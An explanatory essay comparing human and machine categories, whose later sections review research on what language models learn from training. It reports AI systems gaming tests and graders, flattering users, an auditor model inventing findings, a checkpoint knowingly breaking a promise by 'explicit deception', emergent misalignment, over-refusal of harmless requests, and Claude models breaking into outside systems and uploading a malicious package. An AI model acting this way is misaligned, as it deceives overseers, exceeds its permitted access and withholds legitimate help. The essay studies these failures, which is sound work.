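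Suppose a person and a network each get 80 out of 100 images right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images and both miss about four. If they instead both miss eight, each misses 12 that the other gets right, so they agree on 76 images, and κ = (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with equal accuracies, a κ of 0.25 is what we would see if the network copied the person's result on a quarter of the images and responded independently on the rest.

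Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared ten people with CNNs trained on ImageNet, using the images in which shape and texture conflict. The table gives the average κ for several pairs. CORnet-S is a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, and AlexNet dates from 2012.

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
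| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The two networks in the last row overlapped far more in which images were hard for them than people did with one another, but neither network overlapped much with people. Across 16 standard CNNs, higher ImageNet accuracy went with a closer match to people on silhouettes, but not on these images or on line drawings.

However, unequal accuracy limits how high κ can be. If a person gets 95 of 100 images right and a network gets 60, they must disagree on at least 35. Even if the network misses every image that the person misses, κ can't exceed 0.15. This matters for the texture images because networks that go by texture seldom name the shape. If the shape counts as correct, their accuracy is far below people's, and the low κ adds little to the finding about texture. The silhouettes allow a fairer comparison. People averaged 75% on them and the CNNs 54%, so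 κ could have been as high as 0.56.

Even a κ of zero between equally accurate classifiers would not show that their categories differ. Two people with the same concept of a cow would fail to recognise cows in different pictures if one were short-sighted and the other colour-blind. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and CNNs use different strategies. This is broader than claiming that their categories differ, since a strategy includes how a system processes an image as well as how it sorts what it finds.

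### Newer models and harder images

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 kinds of altered image. People still agreed with one another more than the models agreed with them. The model closest to people was a Vision Transformer trained with CLIP's method.

Klein and colleagues checked how much of this could be due to chance by repeatedly drawing random samples of the images and recalculating κ. The gap between people and models remained, but the ranking of models was unreliable because every model's 95% interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. In their simulations, the interval for a single κ was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines. But resampling doesn't correct for unequal accuracy. People's accuracies were closer to one another than to the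 models', so κ could reach higher values between two people than between a person and a model.

Comparisons are also difficult because a given amount of blur and a given amount of noise may not be equally hard for people. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) therefore rank the altered images by how much they reduce human accuracy. They measure the reduction as the difference in the log-odds of a correct answer between altered and unaltered images, divided by the normal variation on unaltered images. They leave out the hardest group because people do no better than guessing on it, so agreement there means little.

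Xu and colleagues compared CNNs, Vision Transformers and models trained on both images and text. The models trained with text were the most consistently similar to people. CNNs were fairly similar on mildly altered images, but their κ with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur or noise. On mildly altered images, Vision Transformers were often very accurate but were the least similar to people. They were more similar to people on severely altered images.

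Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with one another. However, κ doesn't reflect which wrong answer a classifier gives, so Xu and colleagues also measured how often two classifiers that both got an image wrong chose the same label. On mildly altered images, several models matched people's wrong labels almost as often as other people did, so some of what misleads people misleads the models in the same way.

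The models trained with text were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are several years old and far behind the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may make more human-like errors, but higher accuracy alone would not show that they do. On *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images with unusual distortions, the best vision models matched or beat people overall, though people did better than every model on some of the strongest distortions.

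### Whether people and machines take the same test

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argues in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that many of these comparisons are unfair. Performance is what a person or machine does on a particular test, while competence is what they are capable of, and limits unrelated to competence can lower performance. For example, human eyes see fine detail only near the centre of gaze, and a classifier may have to choose from a fixed list of labels that leaves out the sensible answer. Firestone suggests giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each.

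In a study of minimal images, Ullman and colleagues (2016) cropped or blurred pictures step by step until most people could no longer name the object. The "recognition gap" is the fall in accuracy between the last version people could recognise and the next one. If 90% of people recognise the first and 20% the second, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and only 0.14 for computer vision algorithms. The researchers concluded that people use features that the algorithms lack.

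But they had chosen the pictures at the point where people fail, and a machine may fail at a different point. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a later study that instead chose the pictures by where a network failed. In that study, the network had a moderately large gap and people had a small one. The original difference disappeared in the paper's own experiment, which made the procedures for people and machines more alike.

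Comparisons can also be unequal because people get more time to process a picture. In *Humans Beat Deep Networks at Recognizing Objects in Unusual Poses, Given Enough Time*, Ollikka and colleagues (2024) found that people recognised objects such as upside-down vehicles much better than most networks did. When the pictures appeared only briefly, people's accuracy fell to about the networks' level. Part of the human advantage therefore seems to come from extra processing rather than from having different categories. But even with little time, people made different errors from the networks.

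Firestone's argument weakens the case for inferring from a machine's failure that it has learned a strange category, but it also applies to success. If a network matches human accuracy because there are few labels and the pictures are familiar, its accuracy does not show that it has human competence.

### Judging what is alike

Similarity judgments don't need a correct answer, and they provide evidence about clear cases as well as those that someone gets wrong, which are the only ones where errors are informative. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and chooses the one least like the other two. For a model, researchers measure the similarity between the lists of numbers it uses to represent the pictures. If the similarity is 0.8 for a dog and a cat, 0.3 for the dog and a truck, and 0.2 for the cat and the truck, then the dog and cat are the most similar pair and the truck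 is the odd one out.

Guessing which of three objects a person will pick as the odd one out would be right a third of the time. Even a perfect model of human judgment would not always match a person's choice, because people disagree. Given a white truck, a white animal and a black animal, one person may pick the truck and another the black animal. Researchers therefore compare a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another.

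Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used this task to study how vision models organise categories. People's knowledge forms a hierarchy in which two breeds of dog are alike, a dog and a fish are alike as animals, and both differ from a truck. The models did not capture all these levels well. A classifier can label every picture correctly without representing that a dog and a fish have more in common with each other than with a truck.

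The retraining had three steps:

1. Adjust one model, the teacher, to reproduce people's odd-one-out choices.
2. Have the teacher make such choices for a much larger set of pictures than people could judge.
3. Train other vision models to match the teacher's choices.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested the retrained models on new human judgments at several levels of the hierarchy. The models' judgments and uncertainty were both closer to people's than before retraining. The models also learned new categories better from few examples and performed better under distribution shifts, so the human organisation helped with more than matching human judgments.

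In the earlier *Improving Neural Network Representations Using Human Similarity Judgments* (2023), members of the same team applied only a linear transformation to the models' finished features. Such a transformation can stretch, rotate and combine features but can't extract anything new from the picture, yet it brought the models' similarities closer to people's. Much of the information needed for human-like groupings was therefore already in the features, as it was in the bird classifier that needed only a new last layer. But fitting human judgments with too few constraints damaged the finer distinctions, so the method had to protect them.

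A model that agrees better with people after retraining may still have different categories, because the teacher learned from only a sample of human choices. How similar two things seem also depends on what else is present, so a dog and a fish seem more alike next to a truck than next to a wolf. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) finds, judging by its title, that accounting for this context brings models closer to people.

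### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If people and networks both need to predict the same world, they might end up with much the same categories. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, set out a strong version of this idea in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It makes three claims:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly all the information that matters far away. Someone at a distance from a tank of gas needs its temperature and pressure, not the position of every molecule.
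- **Human compatibility.** These summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** A wide range of minds and learning systems arrive at approximately the same summaries.

Networks might all converge on one set of summaries that people don't use. The error-consistency results look somewhat like that. Two CNNs that differed greatly in depth and wiring had the highest κ of any CNN pair, 0.793, but both were far less consistent with people. However, all these networks had learned from ImageNet, so they may have converged on regularities of that dataset, including its spurious cues, rather than on natural summaries of the world.

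Models trained on different kinds of data provide a better test. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared vision models, which were given pictures, with language models, which were given the pictures' captions. For each item, the researchers found its nearest neighbours in each model and measured the fraction that the two models shared. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. This overlap is unlikely to come from training on the same photographs, since the language models learned from text. But the fraction reached only about 0.16, and the paper leaves open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. Captions also record what people chose to mention, so the overlap may partly come from human categories in the text.

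One objection to the idea that natural categories are easy to find is that networks misclassify ordinary photographs that people recognize easily, including clear pictures of squirrels and dragonflies. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks and colleagues collected unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. DenseNet-121, another standard network, classified about 2% of them correctly.

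The score is low partly because the pictures were selected from those a similar network had got wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures occur. When OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, it reported that a CLIP model got 77% of these photographs right, compared with 2.7% for a ResNet-101 that was equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Broader training had removed most of the failures, which suggests that the older networks had too little varied data. This also supports a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which learners approach human categories only after seeing enough of the world to rule out the alternatives. Xu and colleagues' results for CLIP show that some differences remained.

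### Adversarial images that affect people

Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people can often tell which label a network gave an adversarial image. In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, they showed people pictures that had fooled networks, many of them abstract patterns, and asked which label a machine had given each one. With two labels to choose from, people picked the machine's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This casts doubt on what seems to be the clearest evidence against shared categories, which is that an alteration that means nothing to a person can completely change a network's answer.

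Guessing a machine's label for an image is easier than seeing the object oneself. Someone may pick "bagel" for a ring-shaped blur because the alternative is "pinwheel", without thinking it looks much like a bagel. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us about Human Vision?*, reanalysed the data and ran five more experiments. They found that agreement was much weaker and depended on which images and labels the researchers chose. For some well-known kinds of adversarial image, people did not agree with the networks at all.

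In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues tested alterations too faint to notice easily. They showed people two versions of a photograph of, say, a vase and asked which looked more like a cat. One version had been altered to make networks more likely to label it a cat. People chose that version more often than chance, even with unlimited viewing time and even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

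Human vision responds slightly to some of the same patterns as the networks. People showed a small bias in a forced choice, whereas the networks confidently changed their answer. This looks more like a large difference in how much weight a pattern gets than like two unrelated sets of features. Their categories still differ, because a person who noticed the slight resemblance would keep calling the object a vase.

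In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner starts from the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that networks can learn from predictive patterns that people can't interpret. He considers whether these patterns are real properties of objects that human senses and concepts miss, or artefacts produced by the way a network processes its input. An artefact can still carry information. For example, lens flare in a photograph isn't an object in the scene, but it indicates where the light was coming from.

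If Buckner is right that some of the patterns are real, a network that uses them has a different category from ours without being mistaken, and a biologist might even want to learn that category. But some real and predictive patterns, such as the compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied, come from the camera or the software rather than the object.

### Neurons that people can understand

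Behavioural comparisons use only a network's inputs and outputs. Researchers who looked inside were long discouraged because single neurons often responded to seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. A leading explanation was superposition, the idea that when a network has too few neurons for all its concepts, unrelated concepts share neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts before studying them.

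Several findings from late 2026 challenge this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire returned to a famous neuron in an early image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The neuron was responding to a V shape that the two share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata then retrained the network with an improved design but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were in the new version.

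Cammarata reports similar results for language models. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, and about 7% have two related jobs. Much of the apparent disorder comes from neurons extending a concept step by step. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

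*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a separate project at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

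Critics doubt that this makes whole models easy to understand. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token, or piece of text, to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Researchers might be able to understand each neuron without understanding their combined effect.

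Even if the optimists are right, a neuron that people can understand need not match a human category. A V shape is easy to understand, but people don't group cats with cars because of it. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that promotes the word "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Pomerleau could see from ALVINN's connections that the network relied on the edge of the road, but it still swerved at the bridge.

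Descriptions of neurons are also least precise near a category's boundary. Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more precisely they can describe what it responds to. A neuron that fires strongly for ordinary school buses might be labelled "school bus", but we could not tell from the label whether it would fire for a white bus or one with its lights off. Distinguishing a neuron's preferred text from random text is also an easy test, because it includes few near misses. In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons from single models to detect harmful text. These usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so neurons that seemed to represent harm did not fully match the category that people had labelled.

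A category's boundary also depends on how the network combines its parts. The bird classifier's mistakes, for example, came from how it weighted usable features. Similar caution applies to treating a direction (a pattern of activity across many neurons) as a concept, as researchers often do. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single direction that made a language model do four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it.

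However, interpretable neurons would make shortcuts easier to find. If a classifier had a neuron that responds to snow, a researcher could switch it off and see whether the classifier still answered "husky", without finding or making a picture of a husky on grass.

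## Experiments on the preferences language models learn

A language model can have an accurate idea of honesty and still give dishonest answers, much as VAD could detect the road and then plan without using that information. Researchers therefore need to study what models choose as well as what they recognise. In these experiments, a *value* is a stable pattern of choice across situations, such as admitting a failure both when writing code and when filling in a report. Neither a single dishonest answer nor a principle that a model states but doesn't follow counts as a value.

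When a model chooses badly, it may have the wrong concept, such as when it classifies a harmless request as dangerous. It may have the right concept but the wrong motive, such as getting a high score. Or it may have a false belief about its situation, for example that nothing it does can affect anyone. False beliefs play much the same role as poor sensing does in driving.

### How training instils a preference

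Developers often begin with human comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

A reward model can learn a spurious cue if, say, longer answers in the comparisons are usually also better. Suppose it gives two points for accuracy and half a point for every 100 words. An accurate answer of 200 words scores 3, but an inaccurate one of 700 words scores 3.5, so the reward model predicts that people would prefer the inaccurate answer 62% of the time. Such pairs may be rare in the original comparisons, but adding words is an easy way to raise the score, so the language model will start to produce long, inaccurate answers. As in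 a closed-loop driving test, the model's own behaviour causes the distribution shift.

For mathematics and programming, developers often use an automatic grader instead, such as a program that runs tests on the model's code. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes how models sometimes find ways to score highly without solving the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. If the grader accepts cheating, the score itself is wrong, as in the paused game of Tetris. Even when the grader is right on every training task, the model may learn either of two motives that would earn the same score, as in CoinRun.

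A habit can also spread because it tends to accompany high scores, even if the grader never checks for it. Biologists describe the same effect in evolution with the Price equation, which in this setting reads:

change in a trait's average = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward + average change in the trait itself

Suppose a model solves half of its problems, and that 60% of its correct solutions and 40% of its incorrect ones contain the phrase "let me check". If training reproduced only the correct solutions, the phrase would go from 50% of solutions to 60%, although nobody had rewarded it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on internal features of a model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The experiment changed only the layers after the one where it measured the features, so a given text always produced the same feature values, and the averages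 could change only if the model wrote different text. The equation accurately accounted for the changes in the averages over 20 training steps, although the reward depended only on correct answers.

### Length and agreement

Length was one of the first spurious cues that researchers found in reward models. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied three sets of comparisons between answers, one of them generated by a language model, and found that most of the improvement in reward during training came from longer answers. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the gains that people had credited to learning from human preferences. The researchers traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which had learned from the comparisons to associate length with quality.

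Early work also found sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The AI assistants tested often backed down when a user questioned a correct answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

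Backing down does not show that a model lacked the right answer, since the model had just given that answer. It may have learned to please users, or it may have treated the user's doubt as evidence. Some updating is reasonable, because people often question answers that are wrong, but a model that gives way almost every time is not weighing the evidence well.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. The company's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) attributed this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. If users did prefer flattery, the new signal measured their preferences correctly, and the model had not misgeneralised from the ratings. In that case, the mistake was using those ratings to measure how good an answer was.

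To separate a reward model's errors from its raters' tastes, experimenters need to compare the model's and the raters' choices between answers that differ in one respect. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. Preference models chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with people's choices in about 40%. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12) but positively with a strong reward model's choices (0.36).

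The models favoured the features more than people did, which is good evidence of a shortcut. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was worse reduced their disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%. But the experiment concerns the reward model's category of a good answer. A language model trained on the reward model's scores might learn that category, or it might learn to write long answers without learning any category of a good answer.

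Odd habits can arise in the same way. According to the newsletter *When the Policy Blocks the Goal*, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.1 and later models kept putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. The company traced the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality, in which the reward had accidentally favoured words for such creatures.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model, the auditor, to look for faults in other models. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, then for detecting behaviour they had planted in the target model. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target. They also had to include targets with nothing to find, because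 otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. In their best setup, half of the training was meant to prevent false alarms, and the auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 on avoiding them.

The first two rewards were poor measures of good auditing, so the auditor's behaviour does not show that it misunderstood what an honest investigation is. The innocent targets worked like the randomly placed coins in CoinRun, because with them in training an alarming report was no longer always accurate.

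### Alarming words and familiar sentence patterns

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but models have also refused harmless ones that contain alarming words. For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Llama 2, then a leading open model, refused more than a third of these safe prompts outright. The test also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by never refusing.

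A model that refuses to explain how to "kill" a computer program may have a concept of harm that depends too much on words like that. Or it may have a sound concept but refuse whenever there is any doubt. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for the second explanation. Across more than 20 models, those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, as we would expect if models differed mainly in how cautious they were. The same trade-off occurs in driving systems, where braking more readily means fewer missed obstacles but more phantom braking.

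A language model that refuses a harmless request may have misjudged it as harmful, or may have refused without judging it harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, suggests that both faults are possible. The paper identifies one direction in a model's internal activity for judging a request harmful and another for refusing it. Shifting the activity along the first direction made the model treat harmless requests as harmful, while shifting it along the second usually made the model refuse without changing its judgment. An unnecessary refusal therefore does not show which fault occurred. A better test would add an alarming word to a harmless request and check both the model's judgment and its response.

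Sentence structure can also be a spurious cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on questions in which each subject area had its own grammatical patterns. When they kept the pattern but replaced the words, the models often gave the original answer anyway. For example, a model might answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" because the question has the same structure as "Where is Paris located?" The models also often failed when a question was reworded with a different structure but the same meaning. The team found similar effects in existing models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick.

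The nonsense questions are weaker evidence than the failures on well-formed questions. A person who received a garbled message about Paris might also guess that the sender wanted to know where it was. In the well-formed cases, the question was clear and the models had the knowledge to answer it. The shortcut affects how a model recognises the kind of question it faces, which is a matter of concepts. It would affect the model's values only indirectly, if the model applied a principle to some phrasings of a situation but not to others. Shaib and colleagues report that such shortcuts can also weaken safety training.

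### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

A model whose goal is to help the user and one whose goal is a high score will behave alike whenever the grader rewards helping the user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to tell these goals apart. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their method resembles a cue-conflict test, except that the conflict is between two parties' wishes.

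The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described a grader's preferences as fact. The documents did not show any model acting on those preferences, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. Telling a model the grader's preferences directly would not work well, because a capable model may infer that it is being tested. One model in the study wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

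Their first attempts described only one party's preference, and failed. If the grader likes a certain style of code, a helpful model may infer that users like it too. The final method therefore makes two copies of each model. One copy learns that the grader wants feature f and the developer wants its opposite, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants it − rate of f when the developer wants it

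The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), mostly reports this gap in log-odds, so that rates near 0% or 100% don't hide an effect. The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other kinds of task, the model trained to please users scored as slightly favouring the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way.

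They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the average grader gap grew during training. The gaps between other pairs of parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints had merely learned the documents better, those gaps should have grown too. The grader gap clearly grew on two of the four main kinds of task, but the results were mixed on the other two.

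Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred, so the late checkpoint usually followed the grader's described preference over its developers'. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report, gave a similar result.

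This is the clearest evidence in these experiments of a model that understood honesty but had the wrong motive. In one transcript, the late checkpoint called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out. The researchers chose that transcript as a striking example, but the figures in the table also support this interpretation. If the model had confused honesty with finishing the task, it would not have become so much more honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

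The method also gave plausible results on models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing programming tests, and both learned to edit the tests. The average grader gap on one coding feature was 86 percentage points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, compared with 33 for the original. For the model based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training had apparently taught the models something broader than test editing.

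The o3 results come from a single training run and are weak evidence of how the released model behaves after safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reports that the effect did not replicate when a student project tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the invented documents may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous, because they needed many attempts to get the documents right.

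### Why more varied training might not help

Training on more varied examples is the usual remedy for a shortcut, but it may make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* proposes this based on a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very unlikely.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 graded attempts, divided equally among different kinds of task. With 10 kinds, training can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind up to 100 times. With 500 kinds, it can reinforce that trick at most twice. A strategy of working out what the grader checks could succeed on any of the tasks, so training could reinforce it up to 1,000 times in both cases.

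But trying to do what the user wants also works on most kinds of task, so variety alone does not favour either strategy. The difference comes from tasks where the grader is wrong, because a competent reward-seeker scores higher on those than a model that does what the user wants. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers can test arguments like these with numbers.

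Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels helped because the agent earned nothing for running to the wrong place. This remedy has no equivalent for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader will earn the reward whichever behaviour the developers choose to reward. More accurate graders would remove reward-seeking's advantage but would not penalise it. The contrastive test also does not show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several related motives just as seriously, and that these motives carry different risks.

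Penalising bad behaviour has a similar weakness, because a model may learn to cheat in ways a monitor can't detect. Hu and colleagues propose letting the model learn from the cheating that the monitor detects, but confining what it learns to a separate set of weights, which they remove after training. In their experiments, this could also prevent cheating that the monitor missed. They have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

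### Bad code and bad character

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code containing security flaws that the user had not requested and was not told about. In conversations unrelated to code, the trained model then praised dictators, gave dangerous advice and said that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of open-ended questions were of this kind, while the original model gave no such answers.

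The training examples fitted at least two rules, one to write insecure code and another to act maliciously towards the user. The researchers trained the model only on code, but its behaviour also changed on tasks unrelated to code. This supports the worry that training on narrow examples can alter a model's values in ways its developers didn't intend.

However, the behaviour spread according to a distinction that people would recognise. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The result depended on whether writing the code was an act of bad faith, so the original model seems to have had something close to the human concept of bad faith and to have used it to generalise. A model with an alien concept might have changed in ways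 that people could not connect to the training examples.

Later work supports this interpretation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that the effect was strongly controlled by an internal feature they associate with a "toxic persona". Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. Such brief training is unlikely to have rebuilt the model's values from nothing, so the model had probably kept the ability to behave well.

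Learning to cheat can have the same effect as training on insecure code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more willing to sabotage research and cooperate with malicious users. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but mostly did not become malicious elsewhere. The effect of the same behaviour depended on what it implied about the model's character. Højmark and colleagues note that giving such instructions is only a partial remedy and can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

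Models may learn the broad rule because it is simpler. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, trained models to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise changes in behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the models learned general misalignment, which fitted the examples better for a given size of change to the weights. Puli and colleagues explained shortcuts in linear models by a similar preference for small weights. In a language model, the easiest rule to learn may be one that people find natural, because the model already has the concepts the rule requires.

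This evidence has limits. Most of the model's answers, even to the selected questions, were not misaligned. The researchers were also looking for behaviour that people recognise as bad, so their tests would have missed changes that nobody has a name for, such as a slight shift in which topics the model raised. The results are therefore much better evidence that the model had a concept of bad character than that its values changed only in ways covered by that concept. Either way, training mainly changed what the model was disposed to do, and may have left its knowledge of right and wrong much as it was.

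### Mistaking the real world for a test

Models can also go wrong because of what they believe about their situation. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Models may instead treat the real world as an exercise. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

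Anthropic at first accepted the models' claims that they thought they were in a simulation. In an assessment published in September, it revised this view and added a fourth incident. It now describes the faults as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness in pursuing its task. It was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository.

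Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. It had attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72% and had not addressed whether it was real in the other 27%.

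These figures overstate the bias somewhat. The copies were answering a direct question, whereas the original model was working on a task. Unlike the copies, the original had also been told that there was no internet access, so it could reasonably take signs of a real system for a realistic simulation. The comparison does show that Mythos 5 could recognise those signs, so it did not lack the concept.

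Changing the model's belief was a better test of whether it explained the model's actions. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the package, after inserting stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. If a sincere but mistaken belief had been the main cause, the actions should have changed with it.

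But when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. This behavior looks more like a commitment to finishing the task, strengthened by the model's own recent actions, than a wish to do harm. In terms of the three explanations, the model's belief was partly wrong, but its motive seems to have influenced both the belief and how much the belief affected its actions.

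The other two models Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its mistaken belief about permission therefore explains much of its behaviour, though the model was reckless not to check.

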